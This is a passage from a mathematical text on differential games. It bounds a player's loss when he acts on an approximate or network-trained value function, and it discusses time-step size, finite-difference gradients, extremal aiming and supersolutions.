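Replacing V_h by W changes this maximum by at most ε for every action. His choice is therefore worse than the best one by at most 2ε in each step. After τ/h steps,

payoff ≤ V_h + 2ετ/h

against any opponent who holds his actions for a step. In the test game this is true against every control, since only the average of b over a step matters. For the rippled W with δ = 0.001, we have ε = 0.002. With h = 0.1 and τ = 1, player a loses at most 0.04, whereas following the gradient continuously costs him almost 1.

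Shortening the time step can increase the total loss, because small ripples then have more influence. If the time-step error is of order √h, the best h is of order ε^(2/3), and the loss is at most of order ε^(1/3). If the dynamics are separated and the velocity sets are convex, the time-step error is of order h and the loss is at most of order √ε.

Finite differences help for the same reason. The quotient [W(x + h) − W(x − h)]/(2h) differs from the same quotient for the true value by at most ε/h, which is 0.02 in the example. Yang and Kim use such quotients to update the actions. They measured the gradient error separately, and after 180 seconds it was 0.84% in five dimensions and 4.9% in fifty. Their exact solution is smooth, so these figures do not include the effect of kinks.

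Extremal aiming has a better guarantee, with an error of order √h. But Maldonado López and Oliu-Barton prove it only for functions that are stable for player a, and a function close to the value need not be stable. From a state where W ≤ ℓ, player a may only be able to ensure W ≤ ℓ + 2ε at the next observation, so the errors add up again.

One could instead train a network to be a supersolution. A single smooth supersolution cannot approximate a ridge, but the minimum of several can. For the payoff −x², both −(x + τ)² and −(x − τ)² are smooth supersolutions, and their minimum is the exact value. However, a guarantee for player a requires verifying the inequality at every state, and a small average loss at random points is not enough.
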